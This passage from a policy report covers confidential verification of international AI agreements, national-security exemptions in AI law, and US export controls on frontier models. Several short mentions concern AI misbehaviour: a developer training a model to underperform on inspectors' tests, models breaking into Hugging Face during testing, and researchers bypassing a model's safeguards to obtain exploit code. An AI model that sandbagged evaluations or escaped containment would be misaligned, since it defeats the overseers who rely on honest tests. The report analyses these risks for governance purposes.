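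Even a yes-or-no answer discloses information. Suppose a rival knows that a training run used between 10^25 and 10^27 operations and may ask whether it exceeded any number the rival chooses. By splitting the remaining range each time, the rival could narrow the figure to a band about 7 percent wide with six questions. To prevent this, a treaty would have to fix the thresholds in advance and limit how often anyone may ask.

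Both governments would have to trust the processor's design, which is why Petrie and colleagues want to publish it. They would also have to trust the factories that make the processor and the case, and believe that the case can withstand tampering by a state that owns the chip and has unlimited time alone with it. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

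Some versions would protect secrets by limiting what a government can decide for itself. Petrie and colleagues describe an option in which a chip stops working unless its owner installs an update about every three months, and a group of governments could set the rules in the update. A government with Washington's objections might well find that loss of control worse than an inspection.

### Secure enclaves

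A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer in which a program can work on data that the computer's owner cannot read. Cloud companies already use enclaves to reassure customers. In an inspection, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the inspector examine a test program and approve it.
2. The developer encrypts the model and the inspector encrypts the test questions. Each lets only the approved program, running on an approved chip, decrypt them.
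3. The program runs the test inside the enclave.
4. The chip releases the result with a digital signature that identifies the program.

The inspector learns the result and which program produced it, but not the weights. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools.

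Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. Nvidia and Huawei have each built or announced enclaves for AI chips, but Beijing seems unlikely to rely on Nvidia's signature, or Washington on Huawei's. The program needs checking too. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that a common type of enclave does not by itself restrict what the software inside sends over the network.

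The bigger problem is that most enclaves protect mainly against software attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of links between cryptography and AI, describes a trend toward faster enclaves that give up resistance to physical attack. That is reasonable in commercial cloud computing, where the customer can usually rely on the cloud company to guard the building, but in an inspection the party guarding the building is the one under suspicion.

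Hardware security has a mixed record at best. Baker and colleagues found several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the hardware security of leading companies, and they cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD security technology in 2024. Flaws are reported partly because people are looking for them, and some products have improved. But manufacturers can't repair most hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. In Baker and colleagues' illustration, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

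### Sealed test rooms

The inspector could bring its own chips instead of relying on the developer's. In the "trusted clusters" that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector supplies and guards a small group of computers, while the developer controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. The developer brings in the model, the computers run the agreed tests, and only a short result goes out.

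The inspector makes sure the computers give accurate answers. To prevent leaks, the developer searches people on their way out, blocks radio signals and confirms that the result contains no more information than agreed. Nuclear scientists developed information barriers to solve a similar problem with warheads. The two sides would have to trust their own guards more than each other's chips, and a guard might take a bribe. Baker and colleagues reply that developers already run the risk of bribery in their own data centers.

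Agreeing on who may see the test questions is harder. If the developer sees them in advance, it can prepare the model to pass. If it doesn't, it cannot be sure that the questions are meant to test for danger rather than draw out secrets. Limiting the size of the result reduces the risk to secrets but does not remove it, since a single well-chosen answer could be valuable. Harack and colleagues propose "meta-evaluations", tests that show whether a secret test measures what its owner claims.

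Governments would also have to choose a location. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data center that the parties build and secure together. A state would then have to let its most valuable file leave its territory in encrypted form, and might worry about what would happen to it if relations broke down. If the data center were in the developer's own country, the inspector would worry that the host could seize the computers.

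Running tests in a secure room does not improve them. Inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned type of Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts, but there is no comparable physical measurement of how dangerous an AI system is. A developer could also train its model to underperform on tests, and Petrie and colleagues call making tests reliable in that case a very difficult open problem.

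### Re-running a sample of the work

If a developer declares how it used its computers, an inspector can repeat part of the work and see whether the results match. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to collect the evidence. It sits on the cables between a data center and the outside world and calculates hashes of all the traffic. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the traffic records. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the developer delivers the records for them to a sealed facility, where computers repeat the calculations and report whether the results match.

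The developer can check that the device sends nothing else because an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass, gives the developer a copy of the light signal that goes to the inspector. Cankaya and colleagues thus avoid relying on any processor that both sides have to trust.

An inspector can catch a small amount of cheating by checking a small random sample of records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand and 3,200 checks, the chance is 96 percent, however much traffic the data center handles. With one false record in ten thousand, the chance falls to 27 percent, and the inspector would need about 30,000 checks to reach 95 percent.

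The formula assumes that the facility recognizes every false record it checks. But AI calculations do not always give the same result twice, so the facility has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer might hide something within that margin. The design also assumes that inspectors monitor the building well enough to know it has no other connection to the outside. It aims to stop the results of secret work from leaving, not to detect the work itself, though Cankaya and colleagues say similar devices deeper in the network could help detect it.

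The developer would have to store the traffic for as long as the agreement required, including customers' requests that it might otherwise have deleted. Inspectors would not see any of it, but the archive would be an attractive target for anyone else who wanted the data.

Checking models already in use may take less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to detect whether a company has substituted a model that behaves very differently from the one it promised. The method compares traces of the model's internal activity and assumes that the original training was correct, so it could not enforce a limit on training.

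### Several layers at once

Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features on chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three methods each had a 70 percent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time. But failures may well be related, because a secret data center with a small, loyal staff could escape the sensors, the interviews and the whistleblower program together.

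Confidentiality is also hardest to protect when inspection methods rely on people. A sensor can reveal only what it measures, while an engineer being interviewed may know the training method, security arrangements and plans for the next model. Baker and colleagues would restrict whistleblowers to narrow reports made in private. This protects secrets if everyone follows the rules, but the developer has no technical way to make sure they do.

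### How close the methods are

Researchers' estimates suggest that the most confidential methods are generally the furthest from use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. New on-chip meters are much further from use, because manufacturers would first have to develop them and then sell enough chips containing them to replace today's. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what enclave hardware can do with what AI companies offer.

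| Method | Estimated readiness | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Possible immediately, if states grant access | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
| Whistleblower programs | Fairly ready, effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues, July 2025 |
| Secure enclaves | Available on H100 and B200 chips, but not through the model interfaces of the four companies surveyed | *Beyond Training*, September 2026 |
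| Enclaves secure enough for a treaty | Still need research and development | Ansari, April 2026 |
| Hashing devices on network cables | A small team could build a demonstration device in a few months | Cankaya and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Full scheme with a neutral data center | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues, July 2025 |
| New meters on chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Ansari, April 2026 |

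If chipmakers started on the meters in December 2026, the meters would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The shorter estimates call for some caution because they come mostly from people who design or promote these methods, and a working demonstration is far from a device that has survived attacks by a hostile state.

Some of that testing has begun. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system to re-run work from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing operates a test bed in which a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Still, on December 1, 2026, David (in Somerville) judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. If so, a treaty to pause training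 immediately would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. That would expose fewer secrets, since inspectors would find no current work running on idle computers, but the economic cost would be enormous.

### Can engineering remove the secrecy objection?

Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is a fair claim about narrow events, such as a developer presenting the same file it had committed to earlier. But an arms agreement usually needs assurance that nobody did anything forbidden anywhere, which no proof about one computer can establish.

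Verification conflicts most with privacy when a treaty restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that AI research needs relatively few chips and leaves little physical trace, so checking compliance might require international warrants to search properties, files and computers. Officials with those powers would see far more than they need to judge compliance. A cap on very large training runs is easier to check confidentially, because large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity.

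How secure verification equipment must be also depends on whose fears it has to address. Ansari argues that the equipment needs to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, but doesn't have to make it impossible. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, similarly advises against designing verification around the worst case. This standard is sensible for catching violations, because a broken seal gives the other parties a chance to respond. It is much less reassuring to the owner of the weights, who would learn from a broken seal only that the model might already have been stolen.

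Law can add some protection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, binds the inspectorate's staff to confidentiality and provides for criminal penalties for leaks. This should discourage careless or greedy employees, but it would do little to deter a spy placed by a government that would shelter them afterwards.

Technical safeguards therefore address some parts of the objection much better than others. They protect weights most convincingly, because a terabyte is hard to send unnoticed through a channel built to carry a few bits. Methods are harder to protect, since they are small and people remember them. Location and capacity are the hardest to hide, because inspectors have often come to confirm them. Harack and colleagues, among the more optimistic writers on the subject, accept that "no approach will be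 perfect".

The companies whose secrets are at stake seem willing to explore the idea. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026, to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. It is uncertain whether such tools would change what governments do, and Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports no clear consensus on how much difference tested, ready equipment would make. Such equipment could matter much more to a government that fears theft than to one that objects to any outside body judging its compliance.

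## Military and classified AI: exemptions and their effect

Verification equipment is useful only where a treaty lets inspectors bring it. The main AI rules of 2026 exempt most military and intelligence work through *national-security carve-outs*, clauses that remove security activity from a rule's scope. Their wording varies, and a few words can determine whether outsiders may examine a model used by both the public and an army.

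### What the clauses exclude

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exemption depends on what a system is for, so a private contractor's targeting software qualifies. If a police force borrows that software to find suspects, the Act applies and the police must ensure it complies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the lawmakers' two main reasons for the exemption: the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

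An exemption can depend on who is acting. In a 2020 case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice limited the national-security exception to what governments do themselves. If a government makes a telephone company keep records for its intelligence services, EU law applies. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the AI Act's exemption, which also covers private companies, may conflict with this ruling, and that the Court could narrow the exemption.

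States have more freedom under the AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization with 46 members, opened for signature in September 2024. A state need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". "Related to" covers much more than "exclusively for", and "its" lets each state decide, at least at first, what those interests are. In those activities, the state must still respect human rights law and its own democratic institutions. A separate paragraph of the convention excludes national defense altogether.

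*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the national-security clause a "blanket exemption", which is slightly too strong. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention still covers ordinary police work and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses.

The convention also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. The convention's coverage of such a test could depend on whether anyone recognized the danger beforehand.

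The convention has not taken effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and one ratification, by the EU.

The UN General Assembly has treated military and non-military AI separately. Its first AI resolution, in March 2024, covered only non-military AI. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the scientific panel and the annual dialogue, restricts both bodies to the non-military domain.

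Negotiators tightened the resolution's restriction to non-military AI over successive drafts in the UN General Assembly. The second draft only noted that an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact, concerned the non-military domain. In the third, they added that the resolution did "not touch" military development or use. The fourth extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue, and the Assembly adopted that wording without a vote.

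The UN General Assembly addressed military AI in a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). It covers every stage from early design to decommissioning but excludes civilian AI. It encourages states to discuss the subject and asks the Secretary-General to collect their views.

| Clause | What it leaves out | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems used only for military, defense or national-security purposes | National authorities and the European Commission, with the EU's courts above them |
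| EU court ruling of 2020 | Security work that a government does without involving private companies | The EU's courts |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | Activities related to a state's national security interests | Each state, at least at first |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(4) | National defense | Each state, at least at first |
| Mandate of the UN panel | All military AI | The panel itself, under the General Assembly |

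### Why governments insist on exemptions

A government has good reason to keep even honest inspectors away from some military AI. Suppose a navy uses a model to find submarines in sonar recordings, and a test shows that the model misses one kind of propeller noise. An enemy who learned that result would know which submarines to send. Confidential verification would help little, because it hides the model but releases the test result, which the navy needs to keep secret.

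Deterrence gives governments another reason to resist inspection. An opponent has to believe that an attack would fail or do it more harm than good, so a government may want to advertise that it has a capable system while hiding how to defeat it. It can do both if it chooses what to disclose, but an inspectorate with its own right to publish would take that choice away.

Defenders of the exemptions also argue that there would be no agreement without them. The UN drafts support this, since the Assembly reached consensus only after the military limit had become stricter. The Council of Europe had little choice, because its founding statute excludes national defense from its work. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* criticizes the convention's exemptions but accepts that they were "necessary to satisfy multiple nations".

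Still, states have joined treaties that cover security matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to armed forces, and the European Convention on Human Rights applies to intelligence services. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) points out that human rights treaties allow governments to restrict rights on national security grounds. A government that does so must show that the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate.

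An AI treaty could follow the same approach, covering military models but letting a state withhold particular facts about them if it gave reasons. Someone would then have to judge those reasons. If an international body did so, governments would lose the control that many of them wanted the exemption to protect. A national court or parliament could do it instead, but a rival government would have little reason to trust its decision.

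### One model, two customers

Carve-outs are complicated because armies and civilians use some of the same AI. Useful AI typically starts with commercial suppliers and reaches the military later, according to research that Verfassungsblog cites.

A hypothetical company has 100,000 H100 chips in a data center in an EU country. It trains a general-purpose model there with 10^26 operations and sells access to the public. It also gives the country's defense ministry a separate copy, which runs on 30,000 of the chips. This copy has been retrained to help plan air strikes and is no longer set up to refuse dangerous requests. The example assumes that the Council of Europe convention is in force and that the country has joined it.

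| Instrument | Original model and public service | Ministry's copy | Data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered, including risk assessment and incident reports | Exempt | No routine inspection of chips or buildings |
| Council of Europe convention | Service covered, but the state chooses how | Excluded as national defense | No site inspections |
| UN scientific panel | May summarize existing research | Outside its mandate | May summarize existing research on civilian use |
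| UN resolution on military AI | Not covered | Covered, but only for exchanges of views | Military use only, with no inspections |

The AI Act covers the original model even though an army uses a version of it. INNOQ's *Article 2* shows that the Act applies to companies that put "general-purpose AI models" on the EU market as well as to AI systems, while the military exemption mentions only systems. If the company had trained the model for the ministry alone, a lawyer could use that difference to argue that the Act still applied. The ministry would reply that the same article protects member states' powers over national security, and it would probably win.

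Which rules apply depends on who uses the model. The convention gives a company working under a government contract the same obligations as a public authority, so it would fully cover a model that decided welfare claims. If the customer were an intelligence service, the state could apply the convention but would not have to. If the defense ministry passed its copy of the model to the border police, the AI Act would apply to that use.

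ECNL (2022) complained that an early draft of the Act did not make clear whether its military exemption covered peacekeeping and conflict prevention. The final clause does not define "military" either. According to Verfassungsblog, it is just as hard to distinguish national security, which the Act exempts, from public security, which it does not. The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes them partly by how serious and immediate a threat is. A developer can hardly know how serious or immediate a threat will be when it puts a product on the market, and it may have to build a separate version for each kind of customer.

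The exemption in this example leaves the more dangerous version unexamined. Tests of the public model would reveal much of the knowledge in the ministry's copy, because both come from the same weights. They would not show how the copy behaves after retraining, which weapons or databases it can access, or whether an officer can stop it in time.

Exempting military AI from oversight matters less if the main danger is theft or escape, because a model on a closed military network has fewer users and fewer outside connections than one that millions of people can reach. Armed forces also have their own reasons to test equipment and keep it under command, and American agencies already test some commercial models in classified settings. For now, companies train most frontier models to sell to the public, so a narrow exemption still leaves the largest training runs subject to oversight. That would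 change if governments started training frontier models purely for their own use.

The exemption's wording would matter more in a treaty that sent inspectors to data centers. If the treaty exempted only sites used "exclusively" for defense, inspectors could enter the building in this example, since most of it serves the public. If it exempted anything "related to" national security, the government could keep inspectors out of the whole building because the ministry's copy runs there.

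A compromise might exempt only the ministry's 30,000 chips. But those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three months, so the ministry could still secretly carry out the kind of run the treaty was meant to catch. With a limit of 10,000 exempt chips per site, the same run would take about 290 days at one site. A government could get around that limit by linking exempt chips at several sites, so the treaty would also need a national limit.

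Rivals would also be suspicious of each other's exemptions. Washington might see its own military chips as a modest reserve but suspect China of using its chips for a secret training program, and Beijing might think the reverse. An exemption that makes both governments more willing to sign would then make each less confident that the other was complying.

### Separate talks on military AI

Several diplomatic processes deal with the uses that the civilian rules leave out, but none has produced an inspectorate. The Security Council can discuss military and civilian AI together. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that South Korea's president and Britain's deputy prime minister were among those who called for formal controls on military AI in the Council's September 2025 debate. The Pakistani defense minister said that Pakistan's conflict with India that May was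 the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another.

The longest-running talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that by August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from a draft text. The expert group working on that text adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, according to a United Nations transcript.

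The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The conference decides by consensus, so any member could block the proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened it:

1. A clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
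2. By Friday night, supporters had offered to settle for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
4. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

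Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports much the same outcome. States will try to draw up an instrument by 2028 but have not promised to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

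Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. A drone that waits for an operator's command may differ only in its software from one that attacks by itself, and its owner could change that software after an inspection. The treaty would also do little about models that recommend targets to an officer, unless negotiators defined autonomy broadly enough to include them.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding plan that called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it and China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the final declaration, and both the United States and China declined.

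The United States and China have gone slightly further with each other. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. They gave up almost nothing by agreeing, because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The agreement also did not cover AI that warns of incoming missiles or advises commanders.

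### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi extended the idea to conventional forces when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American account comes mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the understanding on the television channel CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions from the interview, in which "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for AI:

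- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first of these promises would bar a ship's defenses from shooting down an incoming missile automatically. The last would allow that, and would also let drones choose their own targets once a general had ordered the operation. It would hardly constrain either country, since political leaders or commanders already order major operations.

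No joint text settles which version the leaders meant. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks contained the agreement. China's account referred more generally to always keeping AI under human control. The September summit in Washington had left a clearer record. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces the numbered list of results that Chinese state media published. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

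According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work in practice, and neither has announced a way to check it. Checking would be difficult even with a precise text. An officer who approved 1,200 targets in a ten-hour shift, at 30 seconds each, would be involved in every decision but might do little more than press a button. To find out, an inspector would need to see the officer's instructions, the information on the screen and how often the officer rejected a recommendation. Few armed forces would show those records to an ally, let alone a rival.

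Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. That is plausible in peacetime, when each government wants control of its own weapons whatever the other does. In a war, a side that waits for human approval might lose to one that does not, and each would have to decide whether to keep the agreement without knowing whether the other was keeping it.

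## Export-control and data laws that block sharing with foreign inspectors

An AI laboratory may need its government's permission to admit foreign inspectors, even if it has no military customers and is willing to show them everything. Export-control law restricts what a company may show to foreigners, and data law restricts which records it may send abroad. Neither makes a general exception for foreign safety inspectors. In the United States, a willful violation of the export rules can carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so a company's lawyers might turn inspectors away even if its engineers were willing to admit them.

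### From controlled item to license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the American controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Before a laboratory helped a foreign inspector, its lawyers would go through four steps:

1. *Is the item controlled?* BIS lists goods, software and technology, with the countries for which each needs a license. It can also impose a license requirement on a single company by private letter. Its rules generally do not cover anything already published, such as weights that anyone can download.
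2. *Is the recipient a foreign person?* The term covers anyone who is not an American citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. In the statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, it also includes foreign governments and international organizations.
3. *Is there an export?* Sending the item abroad is one. So is a *deemed export*, the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as a shipment to that person's country.
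4. *Does the export need a license?* That depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use. Some exports qualify for a standing exception.

Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a deemed export can occur. These activities make up nearly all of an inspection.

According to the same guide, BIS considers only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the State Department, which controls military technology under separate rules, counts every citizenship the person has ever held. BIS would treat an inspector who was born in China and is now Canadian as Canadian, while the State Department would treat the inspector as both Chinese and Canadian. An American inspector is not a foreign person, but the international body that employs the inspector is,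 so the inspector could lawfully read a controlled file in California and then commit an offense by sending it to headquarters. Green-card holders are a harder case, because the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* does not count them as Americans if they work for a foreign government or company.

Model weights have been on the BIS list only briefly. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It promised a replacement but, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, did not make clear what form the replacement would take. Lawyers still disagree about whether the rule has been formally rescinded or is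 just not being enforced. Either way, no rule specifically controlling weights was being enforced when Anthropic released two new models on June 9, 2026.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, had the same weights. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks.

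On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers.

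Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter, because BIS informs one exporter that a particular transaction needs a license. It takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS has used such letters more and more, including to stop Nvidia from selling certain products to China. They usually concern particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

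Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the government had used these grounds against all foreigners regardless of country.

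The government acted after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the order did very little to reduce the capabilities available worldwide, though officials had to decide before anyone had finished those tests.

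On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the controls on Mythos. On June 30 it removed the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Even after June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington over which foreign partners could use Mythos.

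The episode shows how quickly a willing laboratory can lose the ability to work with foreign testers. Before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards alongside the US government. Under the directive, Anthropic would have needed a license to let the institute check the repaired version. The Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and the new safeguards. A government that can certify a repair while preventing an ally's specialists from checking it has a strong position in any dispute over whether the repair works.

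Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such unpredictable controls are a barrier to international cooperation, including the monitoring and information-sharing that shared risks require. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration under President George W. Bush, also criticized the policymaking as ad hoc. But the letters are useful because they are fast, and a government that had found a real danger could not wait months for a rule. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

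### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Most people use a frontier model over the internet, sending prompts to the developer's servers and receiving answers while the weights stay on those servers. Lifting the directive did not settle whether the developer exports anything when the user is a foreigner. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control, each of which would affect inspectors differently.

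| What the company provides | Is it an export? | Effect on a foreign inspector |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, if a rule or letter controls them | The inspector and the international body each need a license |
| The model's answers | Possibly, if an answer contains controlled technology | A test for dangerous knowledge might itself cause an export |
| The ability to send prompts | Disputed | Remote testing is free on the traditional view and licensed on the view behind the June directive |

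BIS's record is the best argument against the directive. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, provided the company transferred no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical access to it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that authority, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

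Commerce could reply that a hosted model differs from ordinary cloud software because of *distillation*, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the article argues, the possibility of distilling a model should not turn every conversation with it into an export.

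The comparison is helpful but imperfect, since distillation may be a more practical way to copy what matters in a model than reverse engineering is for most software. The dispute over distillation by the general public hardly matters for inspections, though, because a test with a few thousand questions yields far too little to reproduce a frontier model, and the developer can cap the number of questions. BIS could accept the distillation argument and still exempt a test with such a cap.

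The model's answers are a harder problem because inspectors who test for dangerous abilities try to draw out information that export law protects, such as working attack code or details of a weapon. A Just Security article raises the question of who counts as the exporter when a model generates controlled information. U.S. regulations define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending. In an inspection, the inspector writes the question but the laboratory runs the model, so the laboratory would be wise to assume that it is the exporter. Its legal risk would then be greatest when the model gave dangerous answers, because those are the most likely to need a license.

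### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump had set up a gentler procedure in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. If a model passes a certain threshold, the director of the National Security Agency designates it a "covered frontier model". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

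The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that licensing has become mandatory in practice. On June 26, with Fable still offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release in July. The center is a frequent critic of the president, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. But any developer that declined such a request would now know that Commerce could send it a letter too.

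Officials finished the framework in early August and went over it with selected companies, but the White House decided not to publish it. The public does not know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who counts as a trusted partner, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government qualifies. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

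The order itself does not bar such sharing. On a strict reading, a foreign testing institute is one of the "other trusted partners", so it must wait until the American government has had access and agreed to include it. On a looser reading, the order covers partners who want to use a model to defend their networks, and does not apply to another government's safety tests. Companies that have seen the framework may know which reading is correct, or may have accepted further terms that the order does not mention.

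At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to share models that were as close as possible to public release, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). An international inspectorate that wanted to examine a model halfway through training would be asking for access that Washington itself had not requested. It also could not apply the American threshold, because the method of measuring it is classified.

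### Data laws in China, Europe and the United States

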